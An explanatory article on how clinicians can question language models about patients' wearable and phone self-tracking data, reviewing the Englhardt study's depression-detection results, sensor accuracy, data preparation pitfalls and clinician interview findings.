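# Clinicians questioning language models about patients' self-tracking data: how the design works and where it fails

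## What the design is and where it came from

A therapist about to meet a new patient receives a month of records from the patient's watch and phone. The records are in a table with one row per day and columns for steps, minutes asleep, minutes at home, screen time and about ten other things. The therapist pastes the table into a chat program such as ChatGPT and asks what in it might be worth talking about. The program returns a page of plain text that points out patterns such as a run of short nights or a few days when the patient hardly moved. The therapist asks further questions, checks the program's claims against the table, and brings the ones that are correct to the appointment.

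In *From Classification to Clinical Insights* (2023), Englhardt, Ma and colleagues had eight mental health professionals question OpenAI's model GPT-4 about a university student's real records. They say they were the first to try language models on data from several wearable and phone sensors at once. They had set out to build a program that detects depression, and its poor results led them to this design.

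### The terms and the steps

Self-tracking data are repeated measurements of a person's behaviour or body that the person enters by hand or that their own phone, watch or other device records. Examples include a mood score typed in every evening and the readings of a glucose sensor under the skin. *Beyond Detection* (Adler, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines passive sensing as automatic, real-time collection of data from everyday life with little or no participation by the user. A phone does this with its location receiver, its Bluetooth radio and a log of when the screen goes on; a watch does it with motion sensors and often an optical heart rate sensor. The resulting data are noisy and have gaps because sensors malfunction and people move around (Ferrara, 2024, *Large Language Models for Wearable Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*).

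A large language model, such as GPT-4 or Google's PaLM 2, is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The text the user supplies is called the prompt, and in this design it contains an instruction and the whole table of data. Chain-of-thought prompting adds an instruction to reason step by step before answering. Englhardt and colleagues did this by asking the model first to form a hypothesis about the person's overall mental health, with detailed explanations, and then to guess, yes or no, whether the person is currently depressed.

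The patient's data first go into the prompt. The model then writes an explanation, meaning its text about the data and any reasoning it gives. In an example that Englhardt and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 picked out 55,755 steps on 11 May 2019 compared with 2,050 on 20 May, and 249 minutes of sleep on 10 May compared with 679 on 12 May. It wrote that the swings in activity could reflect changes in energy or mood. The clinician can then ask follow-up questions in the same conversation, such as whether the short nights came before or after the inactive days.

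The next step is to check whether the model quoted the numbers correctly and, separately, whether its inferences from them are sound. The clinician then asks the patient about the observations that pass both checks. Those 55,755 steps, about forty kilometres on foot, could reflect a long hike or a faulty counter. The table doesn't show which, but the patient probably remembers. The clinician makes any decision about diagnosis or treatment. The eight professionals in the study expected to base such decisions on direct contact with the patient, using the model's observations to start the conversation.

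### Why clinicians rarely use the data unaided

Most clinicians have neither the time nor a method for reading the table themselves. Rogan, Bucci and Firth (2024), in *Health Care Professionals’ Views on the Use of Passive Sensing*, pooled ten qualitative studies of what mental health staff think of such data. Staff wondered whether they would have to review the records before each session, and who would be responsible for a missed warning sign. Some said the data overwhelmed them. They doubted the sensors' accuracy and wanted training, with time set aside to absorb it. Several studies dealt with tools that participants had only imagined, so the findings describe expectations more than experience, but the complaint about workload is plausible.

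The measurements are also varied and awkward to read together. One day's data may include a distance in metres, a count of nearby Bluetooth devices, the average length of a phone session, and "location entropy", which rises as a person divides the day more evenly among different places. Clinicians don't learn to interpret these in training. Professional guidelines cover how to use a standard depression questionnaire in care, but Adler and colleagues note that none exist for passive sensing data, so each clinician decides case by case how to use it.

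The most serious difficulty is that the signals are only weakly related to a person's state of mind. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, correlated hundreds of phone and watch measurements with students' scores on mental health questionnaires. Among the correlations that held in every year of the study, the strongest were with sleep over the past two weeks and with how often a student unlocked the phone at night. Both were only just above 0.1 in size, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. As one would expect, students who slept less and used their phones more at night tended to have worse scores, but correlations this weak support almost no conclusion about one patient.

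Programs that combine many signals do better on some groups of people but lose that advantage on others. Adler and colleagues compare studies by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen depressed person above a randomly chosen person who is not depressed; guessing gives 0.5. One study of undergraduates at a single site reached 0.81, while another with participants from across the United States reached 0.55. Adler and colleagues say that these are only examples and that the general claim would need a systematic review. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning*, a scoping review from August 2025, gives some reason to expect the same elsewhere, because 23 of its 42 studies relied on a single centre or a narrow group such as students or outpatients.

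Part of the explanation may be that depression varies so much from person to person. Adler and colleagues cite earlier work that found over 1,030 symptom profiles among 3,703 people diagnosed with major depressive disorder. The most common profile fitted only 1.8% of them. A program that has learned to look for short nights will find a depressed person who sleeps too little but miss one who sleeps too much.

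### Questions in plain English, before language models

Doctors wanted to ask questions of such records before ChatGPT existed. Patients with type 1 diabetes wear a sensor that measures glucose every five minutes, while a pump logs their insulin, and this soon produces too much data to browse. A group at Ohio University built a graphical display for doctors and noticed that the doctors tended to ask for things aloud instead of clicking. A typical question was "Did he bolus before that" (a bolus is a single dose of insulin). A member of the research team then did the clicking for them.

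Chen and Bunescu (2019), in *Context-Dependent Semantic Parsing over Temporally Structured Data*, tried to automate the team member's job. They recorded real sessions over the data of nine patients, each with about eight weeks of records, and collected 163 spoken questions and statements along with 74 mouse clicks. Their program translated each one into a formal query that could run against the database. Context was the hard part, because a phrase like "before that" has a meaning only if the program keeps track of what the doctor just clicked or asked. Because 237 real examples were too few to train on, they generated 1,000 artificial ones from templates, trained the program on those and then adjusted it on the real ones. It produced a fully correct query for 88.7% of the artificial interactions and 74.8% of the real ones. A simpler program that ignored earlier turns was fully correct on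 22.2% of the real ones.

This older system could misinterpret a question, but once it had the right query, the answer came directly from the database. It could not add observations the user hadn't asked for or connect poor sleep with low mood. The later design uses a language model that reads a table in its prompt. The model can do both, but it can also give a number that is not in the table, which makes its answers harder to trust.

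### The classifier that came first

Englhardt and colleagues released their paper in 2023, and a journal published it in June 2024. They used data from GLOBEM, a collection assembled by Xu and colleagues (the two papers share several authors). GLOBEM covers 497 undergraduates at the University of Washington over ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. Some students took part in more than one year, so the total is 705 person-years. They wore Fitbit trackers, used an app that logged location, screen use, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices, and filled in short questionnaires every week. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) also uses GLOBEM to test early detection of depression.

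Depression was hard to detect in the GLOBEM data, as its makers had shown by running 18 detection methods on it. When trained on the first four fifths of each student's data from a single year and tested on the rest, the best method reached a balanced accuracy of 69.1%, where guessing gives 50%. When trained on three of the years and tested on the fourth, the same method fell to 50.2%. One difference between the years was that students' daily steps dropped by nearly half after the lockdown of spring 2020. A program that had learned to treat a low step count as a sign of depression would then have found that sign throughout the data.

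The PHQ-4, a four-item questionnaire, determined who counted as depressed. *Association of Moral Distress with Anxiety, Depression, and an Intention to Leave*, a study of intensive care nurses that used the same questionnaire, gives the wording. Two items concern anxiety (feeling nervous or on edge, and being unable to stop worrying) and two concern depression (feeling down or hopeless, and taking little interest or pleasure in things). Each is scored from 0, "not at all", to 3, "nearly every day". Totals of 0 to 2 count as normal, 3 to 5 as mild, 6 to 8 as moderate and 9 to 12 as severe. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of Mental Health among University Students* calls a total of 6 or more a "yellow flag" for a depressive or an anxiety disorder, which falls short of a diagnosis.

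Englhardt and colleagues used the total score as their label for depression, so a student who worries nearly every day but answers "not at all" to both depression items scores 6 and is put in the depressed group. Xu and colleagues had used the total in the same way, and they recommended using only the two depression items for a stricter focus.

Each test case was a table covering the 28 days up to and including the day of a questionnaire, with one column for the date and 15 for daily measurements. The researchers left out everyone with a score from 1 to 5, because self-reports and clinicians' ratings often disagree in that range. The model therefore had to distinguish students who had answered "not at all" to every item from students with at least moderate distress. This was easier than the real task would be, since a clinic cannot leave out its borderline patients. The researchers drew 90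 cases, 30 from each of three years, half of them positive. The first year of GLOBEM had no PHQ-4, which is presumably why they used three years and not four.

They gave the tables to PaLM 2, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, without any solved examples. For comparison, they trained two conventional methods on 384 other cases from the same data: a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, and Reorder, the method that had generalized best from one year to another in the GLOBEM tests. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages.

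| Method | Accuracy | Correct out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, chain-of-thought prompt with the variables explained | 61.1% | 55 |
| Reorder with 54 measurements | 58.9% | 53 |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought prompt | 57.8% | 52 |
| GPT-3.5 after extra training on GPT-4's reasoning | 56.7% | 51 |
| Random forest, same columns as the language models | 53.3% | 48 |
| Reorder, same columns as the language models | 51.1% | 46 |
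| GPT-3.5 as supplied | 50.0% | 45 |

Accuracy figures can mislead, as the bottom row shows. GPT-3.5 answered "no" to every case and scored 50% because half the cases were negative.

The 61.1% at the top of the table, which Englhardt and colleagues present as exceeding the state of the art, beats the best earlier method by two cases out of 90. With a sample of that size, chance alone can move a score by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the order of the first four rows means very little. The 61.1% is also the best result from a dozen combinations of model and prompt, all scored on the same cases, and picking the best result this way tends to overstate performance. It seems fairer to say that the language models did about as well as methods built for the purpose. That is still of some interest, because the conventional methods needed hundreds of labelled cases and the language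 models needed none.

Other attempts went no better. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask about anxiety and compared the answers with the two anxiety items, PaLM 2 reached 56.7% and GPT-4 55.6%. When they asked for a severity score from 0 to 12, or for a choice between "none" and "severe", all three models picked the middle of the range every time. Adding the official diagnostic criteria for depression to the prompt made PaLM 2 and GPT-4 perform worse.

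Englhardt and colleagues call the accuracy "far too low" for a clinical screening tool. They also calculate that, without balancing, positive cases would make up 34.8% of the complete GLOBEM samples. In such a group, a program that labeled everyone negative would be right about 65% of the time. They mention a forecasting study that reported accuracy as high as 90.1%, but its program was trained on each patient's earlier records and mood episodes, and a therapist has no such history for a new patient.

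All of these figures come from 2023 models, so 61.1% is not an estimate of what a 2026 model would score. Some of the difficulty would probably remain with any model, because the signals barely correlate with the questionnaire and the questionnaire combines worry and low mood into one number.

### From labels to explanations

The models wrote an analysis of the table before answering yes or no, and this by-product rescued the project. The researchers found that the analysis often described real trends and anomalies and connected several measurements. The yes-or-no answers were close to worthless, but the analysis looked like something a therapist could use.

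They also had a clinical reason for the change of direction. They argued that even a correct label such as "depressed" would tell a therapist little, because it leaves out what treatment depends on, which is how this patient lives and what has gone wrong. In their view, therapy works when patients notice their own patterns and see ways to change them. A list of odd days and shifting habits can help with this in a way a diagnosis cannot. The clinicians they interviewed agreed, and wanted the model to offer observations and questions rather than put diagnostic labels on people. Adler and colleagues came to a similar view after two studies with 41 other clinicians. They recommend that researchers stop trying to detect disorders across whole populations and instead ask how the data, with the added context they need, could help with one patient's particular problems.

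The argument is good, but it does not remove the weakness that made the classifier fail. GPT-4's sample explanation, the one with the 55,755 steps, ended with a best guess of "yes" for depression. Without that last line, the explanation still has dated observations that a therapist can check against the table and ask the patient about. But it also still has GPT-4's suggestions, based on the same faint signals as the "yes", that long hours at home might mean social withdrawal and that irregular sleep could be a symptom of depression.

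## Preparing the data before the model sees it

When a clinician pastes a table into a chat program, the model receives only the figures and the column names. If a column headed "sedentary minutes" also counts sleep, or an empty cell means the battery was flat, someone has to explain that in the prompt. These definitions are the same for every patient with the same kind of watch, so a clinic needs to work out most of them only once.

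### Signals, period and level of detail

Englhardt and colleagues used only 15 measurements, mainly to keep the prompt short, and none of them recorded mood. The clinicians they interviewed expected a usable tool to include at least daily mood and symptom entries. One would start with the patient's reason for coming in and then agree on measurements relevant to it. That seems better than using whatever the watch exports, because every extra column adds 28 numbers in which the model could find a chance pattern.

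Some column names can mislead. "Total distance traveled" comes from the phone's GPS and includes driving. "Time at home" is the time the phone was at home, so if a student goes out for the evening without it, the table still counts those hours as time at home.

A 28-day table contains four of each weekday, which is enough for a rough comparison of weekends with working days, and a clinician can still read it through. But it may be too short to show what is normal for the patient. If a patient's low mood began six weeks ago, all 28 days belong to the episode and none of them will stand out. Averages from when the patient was well would help, if the records go back that far.

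Daily totals keep the table to 448 cells, including the dates, while a single signal recorded every minute for 28 days would need 40,320. But daily totals omit the time of day. A total of 306 minutes asleep could be a short night's sleep or a long afternoon nap, and that difference matters a good deal for a patient with disturbed sleep. Adding two columns, for bedtime and waking time, recovers most of the missing information.

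Anyone who computes daily averages from finer data should check how often the device took a reading. According to *Introduction to Wearables Data Collection and Transformation*, a data guide from the large American research programme All of Us, an Apple Watch supplies a heart rate every 5 seconds during workouts and every 10 minutes otherwise. At those rates, one hour of exercise yields 720 readings and the other 23 hours yield 138, so a plain average of all the readings would mostly reflect the workout.

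### What the sensors get right and wrong

Researchers test a watch by having people wear it alongside better equipment. In *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025), 62 adults spent a night in a Belgian sleep centre with two to four devices on their wrists. The study compared the devices with polysomnography, which records brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone. In *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026), 34 healthy adults exercised on a treadmill with a Google Pixel Watch 3, a chest strap and equipment that analysed their breath. VO2 max, a standard measure of fitness, is the highest rate at which a person can take up oxygen, in millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute. The same group tested Apple's estimate of it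 in *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10* (2026). *Assessment of Wrist-Worn Activity Tracker Accuracy for Measuring Sedentary Behavior* (Naito, Izawa and colleagues, 2026) compared a Fitbit with a research-grade motion sensor at the waist in 51 Japanese heart patients with an average age of 78.

| Measurement | Device | Average error | Range for about 95% of individual errors | Study |
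|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep in one night | Fitbit Charge 5 | 11 min too long | 70 min too short to 93 min too long | Schyvens and colleagues |
| Sleep in one night | Apple Watch Series 8 | 20 min too long | 38 min too short to 78 min too long | Schyvens and colleagues |
| Heart rate on a treadmill | Pixel Watch 3 | 2 beats/min too low | 24 too low to 20 too high | Lambe and colleagues |
| Energy used on a treadmill | Pixel Watch 3 | 8 kcal too low | 73 too low to 56 too high | Lambe and colleagues |
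| VO2 max | Pixel Watch 3 | 0.5 too low | 12.6 too low to 11.5 too high | Lambe and colleagues |
| VO2 max | Apple Watch Series 10 | 6.3 too low | 18.2 too low to 5.7 too high | Lambe and colleagues |
| Sedentary time, 9 am to 9 pm | Fitbit Inspire 3 | 62 min too long | 11 min too short to 135 min too long | Naito and colleagues |

For a clinician with one patient, the range of a device's errors matters more than the average error. Errors in opposite directions cancel out across a group, which is why several of the averages look good. When the Fitbit Charge 5 records six hours of sleep, the patient may have slept anywhere from about four and a half hours to a little over seven.

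The devices are worst at detecting wakefulness. Schyvens and colleagues divided the night into 30-second pieces and found that all six devices detected more than 90% of the sleep but only 29% to 52% of the waking time. Motion sensors tend to record a person who is lying still as asleep. The Garmin device recorded an average of 4 minutes awake after falling asleep, while polysomnography recorded 42. Someone with insomnia, whose sleep a therapist would ask about, may therefore get a record of good nights.

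Sleep stages (light, deep and dream sleep) are even less reliable. Agreement with polysomnography ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The Apple Watch Series 8 scored highest. In a 2023 study described in *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* (2025), the same model scored between 0.2 and 0.4 and did worse than a Fitbit, so even the ranking of devices differs between studies. *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine* (2025), a systematic review, reports that the third-generation Oura ring recognizes about 74% of waking time, much better than the wrist devices, but is only 53% accurate for sleep stages. It is probably best to leave stages out of the table.

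Heart rate is the most reliable of these measurements. The Pixel Watch was off by 2.7% on average, although it had errors of up to 61 beats per minute for two of the 33 people with usable data. Heart rate is easier to measure at rest. *The Influence of Sleep and Autonomic Recovery on Performance in World-Class Swimmers* (2026) cites a validation study in which the Oura ring's error was 1.67% for resting heart rate at night and 7.15% for heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats.

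Estimates of energy use and VO2 max are too uncertain to tell a clinician much about one person. The error in energy use averaged 15%, but it was 2% for one participant and 49% for another. The error in VO2 max averaged 8.65% for the Pixel Watch and 13.2% for the Apple Watch, which placed 18 of 35 people at least two fitness categories from the correct one. The error in VO2 max can also depend on the wearer. In *Validity of V̇O2max estimates from the forerunner 245 smartwatch* (2025), a Garmin watch was off by 2.8% for moderately trained athletes and 9.4% for highly trained ones.

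Both studies by Lambe and colleagues excluded people on medication that affects the heart or circulation. Nearly everyone they tested was young and fit. How far the figures apply to a sedentary fifty-year-old on several drugs is unknown.

### The patient's own baseline, and what disturbs it

A constant error does little harm if the clinician compares the patient only with themselves. If a Fitbit adds an hour of sedentary time to every day, the difference between this week and last week is still correct. Naito and colleagues found that the overestimate was about the same size for people who sat a lot and people who sat less, which is encouraging, but they did not test whether one person's error stays the same from month to month. Lambe and colleagues know of no independent test of this for Apple's VO2 max.

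*A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes a Fitbit feature that looks for unusual values of resting heart rate, heart rate variability, breathing rate, blood oxygen and skin temperature by comparing them with the user's own range. A clinician can do something similar in a spreadsheet by adding, for each measurement, the patient's median and the range that covers most of their days, both taken from an earlier period.

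This only works while the measuring stays the same, and software updates can change it suddenly. *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement* (Sturrock, Moineddin and colleagues, 2025) compared the activity recorded for 253 Apple Watch owners in Canada in the weeks before and after an upgrade. Moving from version 7 of the watch's operating system to version 8 raised recorded exercise by 13%, or about five and a half minutes a day. Moving from version 8 to version 9 lowered it by 9%. The study also compared the two weeks before each upgrade. Exercise was flat before the move to version 8, so the update is the likely cause of that increase. The effect of moving from version 6 to version 7 is less clear, because exercise had risen 10% in the week before the update and then fell 8% after it. Changing to a new watch had no significant effect, but the study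 included only 97 such changes, spread over many models.

Apple releases a major software version every September, and people in the study installed it about a month later on average. To a psychiatrist, a 9% drop in exercise in October would look a lot like the start of a winter depression, and a language model given only the daily figures could easily describe it as one.

Patients may not know that an update happened. The swimmers' Oura rings updated their firmware automatically several times during the monitoring period. *Consumer-oriented (wearable) sleep technology* (2026), a review, says that outsiders often cannot verify whether a manufacturer has changed its algorithm. *From Biosignals to Bedside* (2026) points out that such a change can invalidate earlier accuracy tests, so the error figures above apply to the specific devices and software versions tested.

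Some exports include device information. Apple's health records attach the watch model and software version to each heart rate reading, which is how Sturrock and colleagues found the upgrade dates. Where this information exists, it should be a column in the table. Otherwise, the clinician can ask when the patient last got a new watch or phone and treat the records before and after that date as two separate series.

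### Gaps and time off the wrist

Missing data are common even under ideal conditions. Staff at the sleep centre charged and synced every device, but still lost all or part of the night's data for 18 of 43 people with the Garmin and 15 of 35 with the Apple Watch. At home, people take a watch off to shower or charge it and forget to put it back on.

Missing data does the most harm when it looks like a measurement. Google's *Data presence and true zeros* acknowledges that the older interface through which other programs fetch Fitbit data often returned zeros when nobody was wearing the device, so a day without the device could look like a day without movement. In Google's newer interface, a zero for steps means the person wore the watch and did not move, and time off the wrist returns no data. The newer interface also filters out the "phantom" steps that a watch can record in a bag in a moving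 vehicle. Zeros in records from the older interface remain ambiguous.

Researchers usually infer wearing time from heart rate, since a watch has no pulse to measure when it is off the wrist. Sturrock and colleagues counted any stretch of 40 minutes without a reading as time off the wrist and dropped days with less than 600 minutes of wear. Naito and colleagues excluded every minute without a heart rate. Software from NBDC, a data hub for American studies of brain development, can flag whether a day meets a threshold of 480 or 600 minutes. None of these rules is clearly right. *Using Wear Time for the Analysis of Consumer-Grade Wearables’ Data* (2025) cautions that Fitbit's heart rate values come from an undisclosed algorithm, and that counting every detected heartbeat as wear may overestimate wearing time.

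Even a good rule leaves days that are hard to compare. A patient who wore the watch for 10 hours on Monday and 23 hours on Tuesday will probably have more steps recorded on Tuesday, regardless of how active they were. A column for hours of wear makes this difference clear to the clinician and includes it in the model's input.

The missing days may also differ from the recorded ones. *Using Wear Time* had to assume that people did not choose particular moments to wear the device. That assumption is risky with a depressed patient, because the days when they can't be bothered to charge a watch may well be the worst ones. An average over the remaining days would then overstate how well the patient is doing. The clinician can ask the patient about the gaps, and the answers may be more useful than the average.

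### A worked example: two days in April

Englhardt and colleagues print two sample input rows from 2019. In these rows, "nan" ("not a number") marks a cell without a value.

| | 29 April | 30 April |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 11,430 | 11,427 |
| Sedentary minutes | 1,290 | 1,264 |
| Active minutes | 150 | 176 |
| Minutes asleep | 306 | nan |
| Minutes awake in bed | 11 | nan |
| Minutes of incoming calls | nan | 16 |
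| Minutes of outgoing calls | nan | nan |

The 1,290 sedentary minutes recorded for 29 April must include the 306 minutes of sleep, because 1,290 and the other 150 minutes already add up to 1,440, the whole day. Reading the sedentary total as waking time would mean that this person sat around for 21 and a half hours, and adding the sleep separately would make the day about 29 hours long.

The column names show that the activity figures come from RAPIDS, a program that turns raw phone and watch records into daily measurements. RAPIDS's *Fitbit Steps Intraday* explains that by default the program counts any minute with fewer than 10 steps as sedentary, and that excluding sleep is optional. The total of 1,440 minutes, a full day, suggests that the makers of the data set did not use that option. Subtracting the 317 minutes in bed leaves about 973 sedentary minutes, or 16 hours. This still includes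 time spent standing at the stove and possibly time when the watch was charging.

In the example answer that Englhardt and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 wrote that 1,402 sedentary minutes and 38 active minutes on 20 May "might suggest fatigue or lack of energy". The two figures add up to 1,440, the number of minutes in a day, so the sedentary total includes the night. GPT-4 still treated it as a sign of tiredness, even though the prompt had explained the variables. The same problem can arise with other data sets. Terra, a company that supplies wearable data to other apps, computes inactivity for makers such as Garmin as 24 hours minus active time, according to its help page *Does inactivity_seconds include sleep?*

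A note to the model could read:

> Sedentary minutes are all minutes with few or no steps. They include sleep and may include time when the watch was off. Do not describe them as time spent sitting or as a sign of fatigue.

Deleting the column would be safer. On both days its value is 1,440 minus the active minutes in the next column, so it adds no information.

The sleep cells for 30 April are empty, but the person may still have slept that night. If a spreadsheet treats the gap as zero, average sleep over the two nights comes to 153 minutes, even though the only recorded night was 306. We can't tell what happened from the rest of the row. The step count is almost the same as the day before, and the sedentary and active minutes again add up to a full day, as they would if the watch had been left in a drawer overnight and returned zeros.

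The empty call cells probably mean something else. The phone logged 16 minutes of incoming calls on 30 April, so it was recording calls that day, and the missing outgoing figure most likely means that the person made none. If so, the same mark stands for "none" in one column and "unknown" in another. The note has to cover both:

> "nan" under sleep means the watch recorded no sleep that night. The person may have slept normally. Leave these nights out of averages and say how many you left out. "nan" under calls probably means there were no calls.

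### Three ways to supply the data

The simplest way is to paste the whole table into the prompt, as Englhardt and colleagues did. This needs no programming, and the model can point out things nobody thought to ask about. But the model can also misread the numbers, and the method is impractical when the records cover a year or have an entry for every minute.

In 2023, Englhardt and colleagues tested four layouts for such a table, which were comma-separated values (CSV), plain text aligned with spaces, Markdown (which puts vertical bars between the columns) and LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific papers. They scored each layout by how often GPT-4 and PaLM 2 correctly guessed whether the person was depressed. The first three did about equally well and LaTeX did worse, perhaps because the web text that models learn from contains much less of it. Markdown did slightly better than the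 others, and they used it from then on. The test was weak because the guesses in that study were never much better than chance, and it does not show which layout a 2026 model reads most accurately.

Layout still matters when values are missing. CSV shows a missing value as nothing between two commas, and Markdown shows it as the word "nan", so the other values stay in their columns. A table aligned with spaces shows it only as a wider space. If pasting collapses that space, the later values shift left, and the 29 Bluetooth devices near the person on 29 April appear as 29 minutes of incoming calls.

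Another way is to have ordinary software compute the statistics and give the model only the results. Google did this in Fitbit Insights explorer, an experimental feature that ran from October 2024 to February 2025 for American adults with Fitbit Premium and an Android phone. Winslow and colleagues, who are mostly Google staff, report that more than 13,000 people took part. The feature was for consumers, and Google did not intend it for diagnosis or medical advice.

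Suppose a user asked whether they had slept worse at weekends last month. One part of the system, which Winslow and colleagues call query understanding, identified the measurement, period and calculation the question needed, such as an average or a measure of spread. Another part turned "last month" into start and end dates. The system then fetched the data and computed statistics from a set the designers had chosen, including personal bests and worsts, differences between weekends and weekdays, and departures from the user's personal range. The language model wrote its explanation only after this step, with the results in its prompt.

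The main advantage is that the model no longer does the arithmetic. The same question and data also always produce the same computed figures, and the programmer can handle gaps in the data properly once. But the model can only describe what the designers decided to compute. If nobody thought of counting nights with a bedtime after 3 am, the model can't detect them. The system can also misinterpret the question and return a correct figure for the wrong week, much as Chen and Bunescu's diabetes program could.

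A database gives the model more freedom. In *DrHouse*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built an early version, a "virtual doctor" that looks up facts in a database of the patient's sensor data during a consultation. In their example, a patient with stomach trouble guesses that his heart rate is 130 beats a minute, and GPT-4 suggests an overactive thyroid. When it gets the watch's reading of 69 instead, it correctly diagnoses gastritis. They chose this single example to motivate their design, so it shows that such a lookup can help, but not how often.

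In newer versions, the model writes and runs its own programs. Ask Coach, the expanded successor to Insights explorer, gives the model a description of the data table, its first few rows and some examples of how to write the calculations. The model then writes code for questions that the ready-made statistics do not cover. This approach can handle years of records at any level of detail, and someone who reads code can check exactly what the model did. It still makes mistakes, some of which are hard to spot from the answer alone. For example, if the first few rows have no gaps, the model may write a program that counts missing nights as zero. When the data are missing or too few for a question, Ask Coach is supposed to tell the user so and explain why, a feature that every such tool should copy.

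A clinician with a chat program and a month of records should probably put both the full table and some summary figures in the prompt. The table lets the model look for anything unexpected, and averages, baselines and counts of valid days from a spreadsheet leave it less arithmetic to do. In a product for many patients, software should do all the calculations.

### Preparation checklist

- Settle consent and data protection before any records leave the clinic.
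- Choose a few measurements that relate to the patient's problem, and include mood entries if the patient keeps them.
- Write a one-line definition of every column, with its unit and what it includes. Check whether "sedentary" or "inactive" minutes add up with active minutes to 1,440.
- Leave out sleep stages, energy use and VO2 max unless there is a specific reason to want them.
- Keep zeros for real zeros. Mark gaps with a word, and explain what the mark means in each column.
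- Add a column for hours of wear, and decide how many hours make a valid day before looking at the results.
- Note the date of every new device and major software update.
- Add the patient's usual range from an earlier period recorded with the same device and software.
- Read two or three rows yourself and see whether they describe a possible day.

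## Asking questions and adding clinical context

Once the table is ready, the clinician has to decide what to ask and how much to tell the model about the patient. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who watched professionals use such tools on strangers' data.

### Eight clinicians and a stranger's month

Englhardt and colleagues interviewed eight mental health professionals, six with doctorates in clinical psychology and two with master's degrees. They practised in four American states, in settings that included academic medicine, community mental health and private practice, and their methods ranged from cognitive behavioural therapy to family systems therapy. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists, social media groups for therapists and word of mouth, and gave each a $50 gift card.

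A clinical psychologist and a computer science student ran each hour-long interview over Zoom. They started with how the clinician's own patients track themselves. The clinician then imagined receiving a month of data before a first appointment and looked at plots of 28 days of a real student's data. Before introducing GPT-4, the researchers asked what in the plots might be useful in therapy.

They pasted the data into ChatGPT on a shared screen. In the opening prompt, they mentioned that trends in such signals correlate with mental health symptoms and asked for anything that "could spark fruitful conversation with a mental health professional". The clinicians read the answer, commented on it, and typed or spoke follow-up queries for the researcher to enter. Each clinician then made up a patient and described how they would use the tool with that person. Most of their ratings in a short survey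 afterwards were positive.

The researchers included only students who had scored above 5 on the PHQ-4, because these students might plausibly seek therapy. So no clinician saw what GPT-4 would write about an untroubled student's month. GPT-4 would probably have found things to talk about in that data too, since the prompt asked for them.

The clinicians saw the most value in exploring the data with the patient during a session. One imagined asking about triggers for panic attacks. Others would look for early signs of more energy or better sleep when a patient was unsure about continuing a drug or therapy. One therapist thought she and a patient might link the patient's relationship anxiety to the average length of the patient's phone-use sessions, then track that number to see if therapy was helping. Several wanted forecasts of improvement. Some also wanted patients to question the model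 themselves, which they thought would make therapy feel more collaborative.

The clinicians would also use the tool to find issues to raise with patients. They liked that GPT-4 gave specific dates, because a date can jog a patient's memory. One asked for the questions in order of priority. Another thought the model might do less harm if it offered questions to ask instead of "conclusions for a therapist to rely on".

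The clinicians disagreed about the third use, documentation. One liked GPT-4's neutral boilerplate and could imagine building an intake summary from it, and another already used AI software to document sessions. Others objected that the model might miss major insights and that writing notes is how a therapist thinks a session through.

This was part of a wider worry about shortcuts. One clinician could imagine glancing at GPT-4's answer just before an appointment and taking it as the truth, when she would otherwise have pored over the data and asked what she was missing. Another feared she would remember sessions less well if she stopped writing her own notes. She also said she looks at circumstances such as family conflict, while the model's output focused on symptoms.

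The clinicians formed these opinions after less than an hour with the tool. None of them knew the student or could ask them anything, and the study did not measure any effects on patients. The sample was also small, and the eight volunteers were probably more curious about the technology than their colleagues. The clinicians often spotted GPT-4's errors, but Englhardt and colleagues doubt they could do so while also attending to a patient. This is a problem for the design because the use they valued most takes place during the session.

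### Vital Insight: how experts read the data

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vital Insight*, studied 21 researchers experienced in interpreting phone and watch data for health studies, so the findings concern reading the data more than treating patients.

In interviews with 12 clinicians, the recurring difficulty was that the data leave out the circumstances in which they were recorded. One recalled a motion sensor that registered "little spurts every so often". The team couldn't explain the readings until they spoke to the participant, who had knocked the sensor loose and put it in a drawer.

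Li and colleagues then built a prototype that showed a day's data as plots on one timeline, next to a short profile of the person and a transcript of their chats with a voice assistant. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote summaries of each hour and of the day, a list of anomalies and some questions to follow up. Thirteen experts tried the prototype on one day of one person's data. Eight started with the plots, four with the profile and one with the model's summary. One held off reading the summary because she feared it would bias her. Another said he would have missed a small rise in steps if the model hadn't mentioned it.

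The experts trusted the list of anomalies least, rating it 3.69 out of 5 compared with 4.32 for the plots. They were right to be wary, because the model often marked different times when Li and colleagues ran the anomaly detection ten times, with the same prompts, on each day of a week's heart rate and breathing data. Two long heart rate anomalies that it reported were also wrong.

In the second prototype, ordinary software picked out the moments worth explaining. It looked for changes, gaps, unusually long stretches of one activity, contradictions between sensors, and routines such as sleep. The language model then explained each one and listed the data it had used.

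Twenty experts, 12 of whom had used the first version, tested this one. Each worked on four days of data, two with the model's text and two without, and answered multiple-choice questions such as what the person was doing at 6:30 pm. The researchers checked the answers against short reports the person had filed at the time, which neither the experts nor the model had seen. The experts were more satisfied with the model's text than without it, but they were not significantly more accurate and took about 15 seconds longer per task.

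The model's daily summaries were mostly accurate but vaguer than the experts'. The first author checked every statement in a set of summaries and found that 5 of the model's 235 statements were wrong, compared with 15 of the experts' 136. An expert might write that someone came home around 7 pm, while the model tended to write "later in the evening", which is harder to get wrong but less useful.

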